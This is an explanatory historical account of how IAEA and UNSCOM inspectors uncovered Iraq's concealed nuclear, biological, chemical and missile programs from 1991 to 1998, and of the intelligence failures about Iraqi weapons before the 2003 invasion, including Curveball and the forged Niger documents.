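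### From the first visit to the declaration of 7 July

On 18 April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no nuclear items to declare under *Resolution 687*. *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the IAEA's chronology, records that the agency queried this and that nine days later Iraq declared some materials and facilities but no enrichment program.

The first inspection team arrived in mid-May. At Tuwaitha it found bombed buildings that Iraqi workers had emptied of equipment, wrecked further and strewn with debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq presented as a transformer factory, the inspectors saw long rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply far too large for such a factory. Two side buildings held about 130 one-megawatt transformers, all feeding the central hall. Iraq had buried the power cable, which hid the plant's electricity use from satellites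 but not from inspectors inside. The visit discredited the cover story and ruled out centrifuges and missiles, but the team still did not know what the hall was for.

Two more clues arrived before the next inspection. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left, but American analysts could not tell what the discs were. An Iraqi who said he was an electrical engineer had also fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic separation project. His account alone could have been mistaken or false, but it explained the discs, which were the poles of separator magnets. People who had worked on the Manhattan Project's separators then studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya. Some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq had invested so much in this method.

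The second team, led by David Kay, went to look for the discs. On 23 June it reached a military base at Abu Ghraib, where the Iraqis refused it entry. Inspectors photographed boxed material through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up. When the Iraqis let the inspectors in three days later, the base was empty.

American satellites followed the trucks to another military compound, at Fallujah. Earlier inspections had given Iraq at least six hours' notice. On 28 June the team came with none, and again the guards kept it out, but they allowed some members to climb a water tower just inside the fence. From there, the inspectors saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others made a 30-km detour, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the cargo was uncovered. They fired shots, then stopped and searched the photographers, who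 managed to keep the film. (An UNSCOM briefing, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies republished as *Iraq Concealment* (2008), puts the photographs at Abu Ghraib. Davis and Kay were there, and both they and Tucker say Fallujah.)

The photographs were far harder to deny than a defector's story. They showed that Iraq had undeclared equipment and was hiding it from inspectors, but they could not show how many machines had run, what they had produced, or whether Iraq had designed a bomb.

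Iraq gave a UN delegation in Baghdad general assurances and promised specific measures, but the delegation reported that Iraq's response to the request for access to the convoy's cargo still fell short of what the Security Council had called for. According to the UNSCOM briefing, Iraq later admitted that it had set up a high-level committee on 30 June to deal with its hidden weapons and materials. On 7 July, under the threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its electromagnetic program and its work on centrifuges and chemical enrichment, but maintained that it had complied with the NPT. UNSCOM believed that the same committee also ordered the secret destruction of other banned weapons that month. On 18 July the IAEA's board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

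### Dust samples and documents

The inspectors had also been collecting dust, soil and debris. Donohue and Zeisler's 1992 article on the IAEA's laboratories, *Dans les coulisses*, reports 48 samples of non-nuclear material from the first inspection and 35 from the second. The laboratories could therefore have found evidence of enrichment before 7 July.

*Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections*, Donohue's 2002 article in the IAEA Bulletin, reports that analysts found uranium that did not match anything Iraq had declared. Some had so little uranium-235 left that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The article says that "further inspections and analyses" then led to Iraq's disclosure, but it gives no dates. The newspaper Dawn dates the first traces of enrichment to the May inspection, but it also quotes Donohue, so it may not be an independent source.

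The earlier accounts give samples a smaller role, and neither Thorne nor Davis and Kay credit them with identifying the enrichment process. The separator samples that Donohue and Zeisler describe came from parts inspectors obtained after Iraq's declaration. Scrapings from the graphite pockets that caught the beams ranged from 0.06% to 6.84% uranium-235, which was consistent with what Iraq had just admitted. Early samples may well have added to the inspectors' suspicions, but these sources don't show that they changed events before July. A uranium particle with an altered isotope ratio can show that someone enriched uranium, but not where the plant is or how large it is.

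Iraq still denied that it had worked on a bomb. It had been moving the records of its program, cover-named Petrochemical-3, from place to place since the inspections began, and inspectors had found almost no paper at any site. In September, Kay returned with a team of 45 and intelligence about two buildings in central Baghdad. On the 23rd, the team found calculations for an implosion weapon, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a nuclear core. The next day it found staff and purchasing records across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months.

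Iraqi guards held the team in the car park for four days. The inspectors had hidden documents and hard disks in their clothes, and they read some of the papers to headquarters over the phone. The two sides agreed to copy the documents, and about 70,000 pages went to the IAEA in Vienna.

Separators could in principle have made reactor fuel, but the seized papers ruled out that explanation, and in October Iraq admitted to weapons research and to the role of its Al Atheer site. The papers did not show how close Iraq was to a bomb, so weapons experts had to visit the sites to find out. They concluded that Iraq did not yet have a practical design, if the details Iraq gave were accurate.

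### What the IAEA changed

The agency made environmental sampling part of its normal inspections in 1996. Inspectors wipe dusty surfaces with 10-cm squares of cotton from sealed kits. They prefer these swipes to soil or water samples, in which traces become more diluted with distance from the source. The laboratory first screens the swipes while they are still in their bags. It can then dissolve a whole swipe to measure the average composition, or examine the particles one at a time by making separate images of the uranium-235 and uranium-238 in them.

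The average enrichment of a swipe sample can hide a trace of highly enriched uranium. If a swipe holds 5,000 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90%, the average is 0.73% uranium-235, against 0.71% for natural uranium. Particle analysis, which measures particles individually, would show the one enriched to 90%.

Cleaning rarely removes every particle. In a report in The Fiji Times, Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's environmental laboratory, compares the problem to cooking, where food always splatters and some remains however much you wipe. The Iraqis had poured fresh concrete and painted floors and walls to defeat sampling. Inspectors later found telltale particles in Syria and Iran as well. But inspectors can swab a building only if they can get into it or close to it. A stray particle can also come from contaminated equipment or the laboratory itself, so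 the IAEA takes several swipes at each spot and sends its laboratories clean swipes disguised as real samples to catch false alarms.

The agency also began to accept intelligence from governments. Before 1991, Davis and Kay write, its directors had refused to work with intelligence agencies. By 1993, it was using a member state's satellite images against North Korea. Such help came with conditions. In Iraq, Tucker notes, UNSCOM's staff could not keep classified satellite photographs for their own analysis. Inspectors could also run out of leads. The Wisconsin Project's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* quotes a UN official who said he would send a team every week if he could, "but I don't know where to tell them to go."

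The third change was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must report its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, relevant research, and the manufacture of certain equipment, including electromagnetic separators.

Inspectors may also visit any place on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At Tuwaitha, this right would have let them into the buildings where Iraq was developing its separators. A swipe sample taken there might have exposed the program in the 1980s.

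Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect because Iraq had not declared it. The Protocol lets the IAEA choose an undeclared location for environmental sampling, but a state that is unable to provide access can offer an adjacent place or "other means". The IAEA also needs a reason to suspect the location, because it may not use the Protocol for routine searches. The state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive information, provided they can still do their job. Sampling across a wide area might find a plant nobody has identified, but the IAEA's board must approve it separately.

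These rights are far weaker than those the UN imposed on Iraq in 1991, and the IAEA can apply the Protocol only to states that have accepted it.

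## Iraq's concealment from UNSCOM, 1991–1998

While the IAEA dismantled Iraq's nuclear program, UNSCOM dealt with the country's chemical and biological weapons and with missiles that could fly more than 150 km. Iraq had used missiles and chemical weapons in war, so it could not deny having them. Instead, it lied about how many it had made, how advanced they were and what had become of them. It denied having any biological weapons.

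### The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret

Soon after the Gulf War, the Iraqi presidency collected reports on the banned weapons its forces still had. A high-level committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz then decided to give UNSCOM only some of them. This account comes from UNSCOM's last major report, as quoted in *The Jan 25 UNSCOM Report*, a newsletter article hostile to Saddam Hussein. In a 1998 briefing republished by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM described a document dated 4 April 1991, one day after the Security Council passed *Resolution 687*, in which a high-level committee told the Al Atheer nuclear weapons plant how to hide its real work.

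Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and withheld 85, according to the UNSCOM figures that FAS reproduces. It declared 38,000 chemical munitions, including empty ones, and withheld 46,000. It declared no biological weapons.

That summer, after nuclear inspectors had photographed the convoy of separator parts, Iraq destroyed much of what it had kept back. *Resolution 687* required it to do this under international supervision. Iraq instead blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert, melted down other items, and told UNSCOM nothing until March 1992. In a 1997 letter, it told the Security Council that "no written and no visual records were kept", because nobody had foreseen a need to prove the destruction. UNSCOM quoted the letter in another part of its briefing (republished by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008) and added that Iraq had planted, moved and removed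 wreckage at some sites.

Iraq's excuse makes some sense, because in the summer of 1991 Iraq was still denying that it had these weapons, and a film of their destruction would have proved its declaration false. But without a film, UNSCOM had to reconstruct the events from scrap metal and the testimony of officials, some of whom the government had coached.

The secret destruction also let Iraq falsify its material balance. It declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles on its own. The true number was 83, as UNSCOM explained in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had added six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build missiles and engines itself. The false declaration probably accounted for six imported Scuds that Iraqi engineers had used up in this secret work. Outsiders could find out how many Scuds Iraq had received, so inspectors would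 have asked about any that were missing.

Once Iraq admitted making its own missile engines, UNSCOM could no longer use the number of imported Scuds as an upper limit on how many missiles Iraq could have had. Iraq gave no conclusive evidence of how many engines it had built, and UNSCOM concluded that it had no firm basis for accounting for the missiles. Iraq later acknowledged that it had chosen secret destruction partly to hide its success in missile production, as UNSCOM reported in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues*.

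False entries in one account also made others unreliable. Before August 1995, Iraq had listed the bombs and warheads it had filled with biological agents as chemical weapons. When Iraq reclassified them, UNSCOM had to discard its accounting of chemical munitions too.

### Seventeen missing tonnes of growth medium

Until mid-1995 Iraq maintained that its only biological program had been basic military research by ten people at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, who had produced ten papers. UNSCOM had little physical evidence to the contrary. Tucker writes that two weeks before UNSCOM's first biological team reached Salman Pak in August 1991, Iraqis tore down the buildings that housed the fermenters and an aerosol test chamber. They crushed the chamber, dumped it several kilometers away, and covered the site with fresh earth.

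Iraq's list of ten scientists was itself suspicious because it named top officials and technical staff but hardly anyone in between. Inspectors deduced that Iraq was hiding the people who ran the work. UNSCOM eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

Trade records provided better evidence. Foreign suppliers told UNSCOM how much complex growth medium Iraq had bought. Laboratories use this nutrient mixture to grow bacteria. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for the medium in autumn 1994. UNSCOM published the figures the following April in a United Nations (1995) report on monitoring in Iraq.

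In 1988, an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which use it to identify infections, and that the agency had ordered far too much by mistake. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year in total. The shipment would have lasted almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage.

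| Growth medium from the 1988 purchases | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imported | 39 |
| Found in storage | 22 |
| Missing | 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used in seven years, 1988–1994 | 1.4 |
| Missing even if hospitals had used only this stock | 15.6 |

Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium to hospitals in 1989, still in the original drums, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the delivery records. There had been riots, so this was possible, but it fitted badly with the other facts. By Iraq's account, none of the medium had gone to areas without riots, such as the Baghdad region. No one had sent the affected hospitals a replacement, although tonnes of the same medium were in storage in good condition.

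The shipment of growth medium did not fit Iraq's claim that it was for hospitals. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, while hospitals normally buy packets of 0.1 to 1 kg because medium spoils quickly once opened. It lacked the types hospitals use most but included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that produces botulinum, a paralysing toxin. Iraq's Ministry of Health had meanwhile kept buying small quantities for hospitals through its own import division. It once ordered kilograms of two media only months after another agency had bought more than two tonnes of the same ones. Iraq produced documents to show that the ministry had received the large shipment, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

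The balance was convincing because its first entry came from companies outside Iraq, so Iraq could falsify only its account of what happened to the medium after it arrived. But the balance could not show which organisms Iraq had grown, where it had grown them, or whether it had put any into weapons. UNSCOM cautiously concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials to make agents for weapons and had used some of them for that purpose.

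By publishing the gap, UNSCOM also told Iraq exactly how much it had to explain. UNSCOM strongly suspected that when Iraq drafted a new declaration in July 1995, it adjusted its figures for agent production and medium use until they accounted for the missing tonnes. According to Tucker, Iraqi officials habitually worked out what the inspectors knew and admitted only that much, until the inspectors learned to withhold some of their evidence.

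### The feed factory at Al Hakam

UNSCOM already suspected that some of the medium had gone to Al Hakam, a plant Iraq had built in 1988 at a remote desert site about 60 km from Baghdad. No foreign contractor or supplier ever visited Al Hakam. According to a United Nations (2005) account, Iraq had learned from its chemical weapons complex near Samarra, which foreign companies had largely designed and built, with their own contractors on site.

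Iraq said the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes grown in fermenters. It also made a bacterial pesticide. Both products gave Iraq a reason to own fermenters and employ people who could run them.

Iraq said that one building would house animals for feeding trials, but the building had fine filters on both the incoming and outgoing air. Iraq explained that it wanted to prevent the spread of animal diseases. UNSCOM thought such filters made sense for experiments with infectious agents and had little use in feeding trials. A supplier said that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied it, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, officials said that particular page of the plans was lost.

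Iraq claimed it had intended Al Hakam to be one of the world's largest plants of its type, but could not produce a single public announcement of it. Iraq had also bought a fermenter for the plant with a false end-user certificate, the document that states where exported goods will go. The certificate named a different site and owner.

Tucker cites the pesticide line's spray dryer as another clue. It could produce particles so fine that they would hang in the air instead of settling on crops. This would be a defect in a pesticide but useful in a weapon that has to be inhaled.

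The inspectors disagreed about Al Hakam. An internal report on a 1994 inspection found that the plant could not produce biological weapons, according to a former UNSCOM official's account summarized in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. Some members of the team were furious. Tucker explains that many inspectors were inclined to believe the finding because Al Hakam lacked the containment that a Western plant would need to protect its workers and neighbours from anthrax, and they assumed Iraq would not take the risk. The lack of containment misled them because the plant's managers were willing to endanger their own staff. At the Soviet sites, by contrast, visitors had found more containment than a medicine factory would need.

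The same 1994 report cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura. Iraq later admitted that the plant's six vaccine fermenters had produced about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin between November 1990 and mid-January 1991. Daura was a real vaccine plant that Iraq had converted in a few months, so inspectors would have found nothing false in its civilian purpose, however closely they looked.

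### What Iraq admitted, and when

Iraq admitted its biological program five weeks before the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and former weapons chief, although writers sometimes credit his defection with exposing it.

At the end of May 1995, Aziz offered UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, a bargain. If UNSCOM would say that the chemical and missile files were closed and that monitoring worked, and the IAEA would say the same of the nuclear file, Iraq would address the biological question in late June. Ekeus did not close the files, but he reported to the Security Council that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was complete. On 1 July Iraq gave him a short oral account of an offensive biological program, saying it had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam but had never put any into weapons.

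Iraq probably confessed to production at this point because of the growth medium and the evidence about Al Hakam. It wanted the Security Council to lift the sanctions, and the unexplained medium was an obstacle. It probably confessed to nothing more because inspectors had strong evidence of large-scale production but much less evidence of weapons.

On 17 July Saddam threatened to end cooperation unless the Council made progress towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister soon set 31 August as the deadline. On 4 August Iraq delivered what it called a full, final and complete declaration of its biological program, in which it still denied having filled any weapons with biological agents.

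On 7 August Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. Within a week Iraq had withdrawn the deadline and told Ekeus that Kamel had been hiding information from UNSCOM and from his own government. On 17 August Iraqi officials told Ekeus to disregard the declaration they had given him thirteen days earlier. They admitted that Iraq had begun filling 166 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents in December 1990 and had deployed them at four sites during the war.

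Iraq said that 100 of the 166 bombs held botulinum toxin, 50 held anthrax and 16 held aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. UNSCOM's last major report, circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), gives a total of 157 instead. Both totals are Iraq's own claims, and UNSCOM could confirm neither. Iraq said that it had destroyed more than 1,000 bombs of this type, including chemical ones, but about 500 were too badly damaged for inspectors to count. UNSCOM therefore asked for records of the bombs' parachute tail sections, which would at least show the maximum number of bombs Iraq could have made, though not how many had held biological agents.

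On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that he had still not received a single document. Shortly afterwards, as he was heading to the airfield, an Iraqi general asked him to stop at a farm at Haidar, which the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus and his team found boxes with more than half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, videotapes and missile parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program, but many dealt with the chemical, biological and missile programs.

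Iraq said that Kamel had hidden the papers on his own, but aerial images suggested otherwise. According to FAS's summary of UNSCOM's evidence, the images showed nothing stored at the farm before he left, but a lot of activity and the delivery of containers the day after. Senior defectors said that Iraq's Special Security Organization had brought the papers from hiding places around Baghdad and sorted out which to hand over and which to keep. The Iraq Inquiry adds that several containers left the farm shortly before Ekeus arrived. Some papers were also obviously missing from the collection, such as the headquarters files of the military industry.

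Ekeus met Kamel in Jordan on his way home, after Iraq had already admitted to the filled weapons and handed over the documents. Iraq therefore made these disclosures because it feared what Kamel would say.

The papers also exposed Iraq's deception about the nerve agent VX. Iraq had said that it made VX only in a laboratory, from April 1987 to September 1988, and then gave up. The papers showed that work began by May 1985 and continued until December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that production had reached an industrial scale. As recently as June, Ekeus had told the Council that the chemical file was largely complete. UNSCOM later acknowledged that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years, and that its own earlier favourable findings had generally rested on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

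### What the monitoring system could not reveal

UNSCOM's second task was to make sure that Iraq did not restart its weapons programs. Iraq delayed the monitoring system by refusing until November 1993 to acknowledge the Security Council resolution that required it, and the biological part was not fully running until April 1995. By that October it covered 79 sites, of which only five were known to have played a significant role in the biological weapons program. The others included 35 research institutes and universities, 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and eight diagnostic laboratories. UNSCOM had to cover so many sites because small, ordinary equipment can make biological agents, and because it did not trust Iraq's account of its production sites.

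At each site with dual-use equipment, inspectors kept an inventory that Iraq had to update when it moved or bought anything. Inspectors based in Baghdad made most of their visits without notice. Twenty-two cameras covered three of the biological sites, including Al Hakam, and staff in Baghdad analysed live images and tapes. The inspectors made over 150 visits in about six months, more than 20 of them to Al Hakam. The other 78 sites therefore averaged fewer than two visits each.

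UNSCOM's monitoring system worked within its limits. In April 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to stop using five machines it had bought to make missile engines, and to prepare them for destruction. Workers kept using them, mainly in view of UNSCOM's cameras, and Iraq had to destroy the machines in July. That summer, chemical inspectors also noticed that Iraq had moved and used four major pieces of tagged equipment without permission.

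But a camera could only record what was happening in front of it. In April 1995, 16 of the 24 cameras that UNSCOM had installed for biological monitoring were at Al Hakam, which Iraq still claimed had always been a feed factory. The cameras could help show that nobody was making anthrax there in 1995, but not that the plant had made more than 8,000 litres of it in 1990, as Iraq later admitted.

The monitoring system also could not cover sites that UNSCOM did not know about. Most monitoring inspections were at places Iraq had declared, and UNSCOM warned that it could not be certain it was watching every place it should. Research was even harder to detect. According to UNSCOM's 1998 briefing, Iraqi engineers tried in 1993 and 1994 to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring at the time.

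No-notice visits should have made up for some of this, but Iraq worked hard to predict them. Its agents bugged inspectors' hotel rooms and offices and tapped their telephones. Tucker, citing a German magazine, reports that when Ekeus met Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognized Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had himself placed in UNSCOM. Iraq also demanded 15 hours' notice of helicopter trips so that its air defences would not fire. To hide their destination, inspectors named a large block of airspace, but even that could warn Iraq if it was concealing something there. By 1999 UNSCOM believed that Iraq had often worked out when and where inspections would take place, and wrote that effective monitoring could not allow "sanctuaries in time".

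### Looking for the people who did the hiding

The documents at Haidar had stayed hidden for more than four years. UNSCOM did not believe that one man could have hidden them alone, and in spring 1996 it began a series of inspections to find the organization responsible. Even if inspectors could not find the weapons, they might find the trucks and guards used to move them, or the orders to do so.

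Inspectors had one well-documented case of concealment. In July 1991, Major Izzadin al-Majid, an officer of the Special Republican Guard, received tools and parts for making Scud engines, and his superiors told him to hide them at his villa outside Baghdad. They stayed there until the Guard collected them in March 1992, the same month Iraq announced that it had already destroyed its hidden weapons. UNSCOM learned of this from sources other than the Iraqi government. When it asked, Iraq blamed Hussein Kamel and said the equipment came from about ten truckloads it had taken to Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit, to blow up.

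UNSCOM discovered that more than 100 vehicles had been at Al Alam in early July 1991 and had stayed until 18 July. It saw no sign of destruction there until 22 July, after the vehicles had left. UNSCOM searched government and security offices for records of so large a movement and found none. It learned that convoys under Special Security control could travel without papers and pass checkpoints freely, which helps explain the missing records. Nobody could say what was in the vehicles or where they went.

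Aerial photographs were most useful when Iraq gave an exact time and place. Iraq declared that 15 special warheads, the type it had made for chemical and biological agents, reached Nibai at ten in the evening on 8 July 1991. It said it destroyed them there the next day, and it supplied a supporting document. A photograph of Nibai taken on 9 July showed neither warheads nor any destruction. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies records another case, in which UNSCOM's images showed warheads leaving a hiding place about ten days before Iraq said they had.

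The July 1991 pictures must have come from a government, presumably the American one, because UNSCOM had no aircraft over Iraq until the US lent it a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, later that summer. The pictures could prove that Iraq's story was wrong, but not that the weapons still existed.

Iraq said it had destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. UNSCOM marked the sites with large crosses so that it could find them in aerial pictures, then checked images from the time, which showed that no destruction had taken place that July. Iraq then said it had destroyed the launchers in October. For six years, until August 1997, it had coached its witnesses to give the false July date. If the second account was true, the launchers no longer existed, and Iraq had been lying about when it destroyed them.

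The new inspections took UNSCOM into the offices and barracks of the organizations that protected Saddam, and Iraq resisted. In March 1996, Iraq held up one team five times in ten days. Inspectors waited outside the Ministry of Irrigation for 18 hours. When they got in, they found an incinerator burning, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman conceded that any incriminating papers were probably gone.

In June Iraq closed five military bases to inspectors. Ekeus then agreed with Aziz that inspectors could go anywhere but would respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns and follow special procedures at sites Iraq called sensitive. The Washington Institute reports that Iraq later declared some of the places UNSCOM wanted to see "presidential areas" and kept inspectors out of them.

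In March 1997 an UNSCOM team visited 17 sites connected with the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence services and found nothing banned. Later that year, teams regularly met delays, missing files, recently cleared rooms and wiped computers, and saw convoys leave in response to their arrival. UNSCOM took this as further evidence of continuing concealment. But security services have papers they do not want foreigners to read whether or not they are hiding weapons, and no weapons turned up after the 2003 invasion. UNSCOM itself called the new information from these inspections "circumstantial" and admitted that the inspections had done considerable political damage.

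In July 1998, an UNSCOM inspector searching air force headquarters found a document on Iraq's use of chemical munitions in the 1980s, of a kind that Iraq had long said did not exist. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and had not returned it by January 1999, although the Security Council had demanded it. Team members had already noted some of the figures, which showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Iraq might therefore have had 6,000 more bombs in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed, and UNSCOM no longer had a reliable starting point for its account of Iraq's chemical weapons.

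### The dispute over spying

Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and the way the commission worked made the charge hard to dismiss. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, some from defence laboratories. It used foreign intelligence to help choose many of its targets. Before each U-2 flight, it told the US government which places it wanted to photograph. Tucker, a former inspector, thought that national interests influenced many of his colleagues, if only unconsciously.

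On 29 October 1997 Iraq imposed conditions on the inspections that the United Nations (1998) called unacceptable. It ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave and demanded an end to the U-2 flights. The crisis over access continued, and in January 1998 Iraq stopped another concealment inspection after one day.

In January 1999, after the inspectors had left Iraq, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of the concealment inspections before he resigned in August 1998, made similar charges. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM at the time, denied letting any government use the commission for its own ends.

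Searching for hidden material was difficult to separate from tracking Saddam, because UNSCOM believed that Special Security, which protected him, was also moving the material. An intercepted call could show inspectors where a box of documents was going and show a hostile government where Saddam was. Iraq therefore had a reason to block these inspections even if it had no weapons left. But it had been deceiving inspectors since April 1991, before UNSCOM's first inspection.

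### The end of the inspections

In August 1998 Iraq declared that UNSCOM must either prove that Iraq still had banned items or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the resolutions put the burden of proof on Iraq, which controlled the evidence, and neither side gave way. On 15 December Butler reported that, without full cooperation, the commission was "not able to conduct the substantive disarmament work" the Council had ordered. Aziz claimed that Iraq had cooperated fully and complained that a large team had arrived without the agreed notice and behaved provocatively. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the Council that the evidence presented "a mixed picture".

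The United States and Britain responded to Butler's report with four days of missile attacks. UNSCOM's inspectors had left shortly before, and Iraq refused to let them return (IPS, *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work*, 1999).

Between 1992 and 1994, UNSCOM's teams destroyed 30 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, 70 tonnes of sarin and 600 tonnes of mustard agent. They levelled Al Hakam with explosives in June 1996. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programs no longer existed. But UNSCOM still had no verifiable account of the weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own in 1991.

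## The wrong conclusion that Iraq still had weapons, 1998–2004

A year after UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the Security Council created a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Six months later, Ritter (2000) wrote in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that efforts to resume inspections had long been at an impasse. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002. In the meantime, the IAEA checked a store of uranium at Tuwaitha once a year.

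American analysts therefore had to judge Iraq largely by its past, and they had already underestimated it twice. In November 1990 they expected no Iraqi nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. They had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq admitted in 1995 to making 30,165. Both examples come from the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a commission the US president had asked to find out what went wrong.

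The commission thought it was reasonable at first to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programs and never fully accounted for its old stocks. But over time this suspicion "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and when it appeared, some took it as a sign of good concealment. A CIA study also criticized the intelligence agencies for not directing their collection at the question of whether the programs still existed, according to Government Executive's *CIA report offers fresh critiques of Iraq intelligence* (2005).

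### The October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate, whose main claims appear in the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. The agencies estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it made in the previous year, and believed that most parts of the biological program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

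The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of these programs. They blamed Iraq's "vigorous denial and deception efforts" and stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the programs. Because they attributed missing evidence to concealment, a lack of evidence could not have counted against that judgment.

UNSCOM had not fully accounted for Iraq's missiles. The agencies inferred from these "gaps in Iraqi accounting" that Saddam had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, although missing paperwork could also have explained the gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that analysts had also failed to track how far the weapons and agents left over from 1991 had deteriorated.

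The nuclear claim rested mostly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets, and their dimensions and material matched those of tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story. The State Department's intelligence office disagreed, partly because Iraq had made so little effort to hide the purchases. This was a better use of the evidence, because Iraq would probably have been more secretive about buying equipment for a bomb than about buying rocket parts.

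The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. Critics reply that Washington had wanted Saddam gone since the mid-1990s, and that in this atmosphere hardly anyone considered whether he had disarmed. The finding does not rule this out, because analysts can share an assumption without being pressured to adopt it.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

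Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile units to produce biological agents. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports based on his statements. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him. The agency's human intelligence branch, which saw its role as only passing on information, did not try to check his reliability.

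There were early warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 an American official was allowed to meet him, to check him for signs of exposure to a germ weapon in an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The result was inconclusive, but Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noted that images of one site showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly used. Analysts set the problem aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence.

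A CIA division chief recalled that a representative of the foreign service told him over lunch in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief said he passed the warning on, but officials remember what happened next differently.

Readers of the estimate could not have known how much the claim relied on Curveball. The agencies attributed it to multiple sources, but the others had supplied only one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 and then failed to withdraw his report. Another took back his story in 2003. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", but its drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible.

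On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, he held up a vial of powder and said that Saddam had stockpiles of biological weapons. Nobody had told him of the doubts about Curveball. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004.

### The inspections of 2002–2003

UNMOVIC, led by the former IAEA head Hans Blix, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no mobile laboratories, but it did deal with one real violation, a new missile called the Al Samud II. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, which contains the findings of the group's search of Iraq after the invasion, reports that Iraq gave details of the missile in its declaration of December 2002. Critics judged the declaration incomplete and a rehash of old information. In February 2003 a panel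 of experts reviewed the missile, and the UN banned it and ordered its destruction. Iraq had begun to destroy its stock when the inspectors withdrew in March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

The IAEA quickly rejected another claim, about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The documents the United States gave it about the sale had false signatures and letterhead, and one mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An Italian journalist had given the documents to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA had not examined them properly before President Bush said publicly that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

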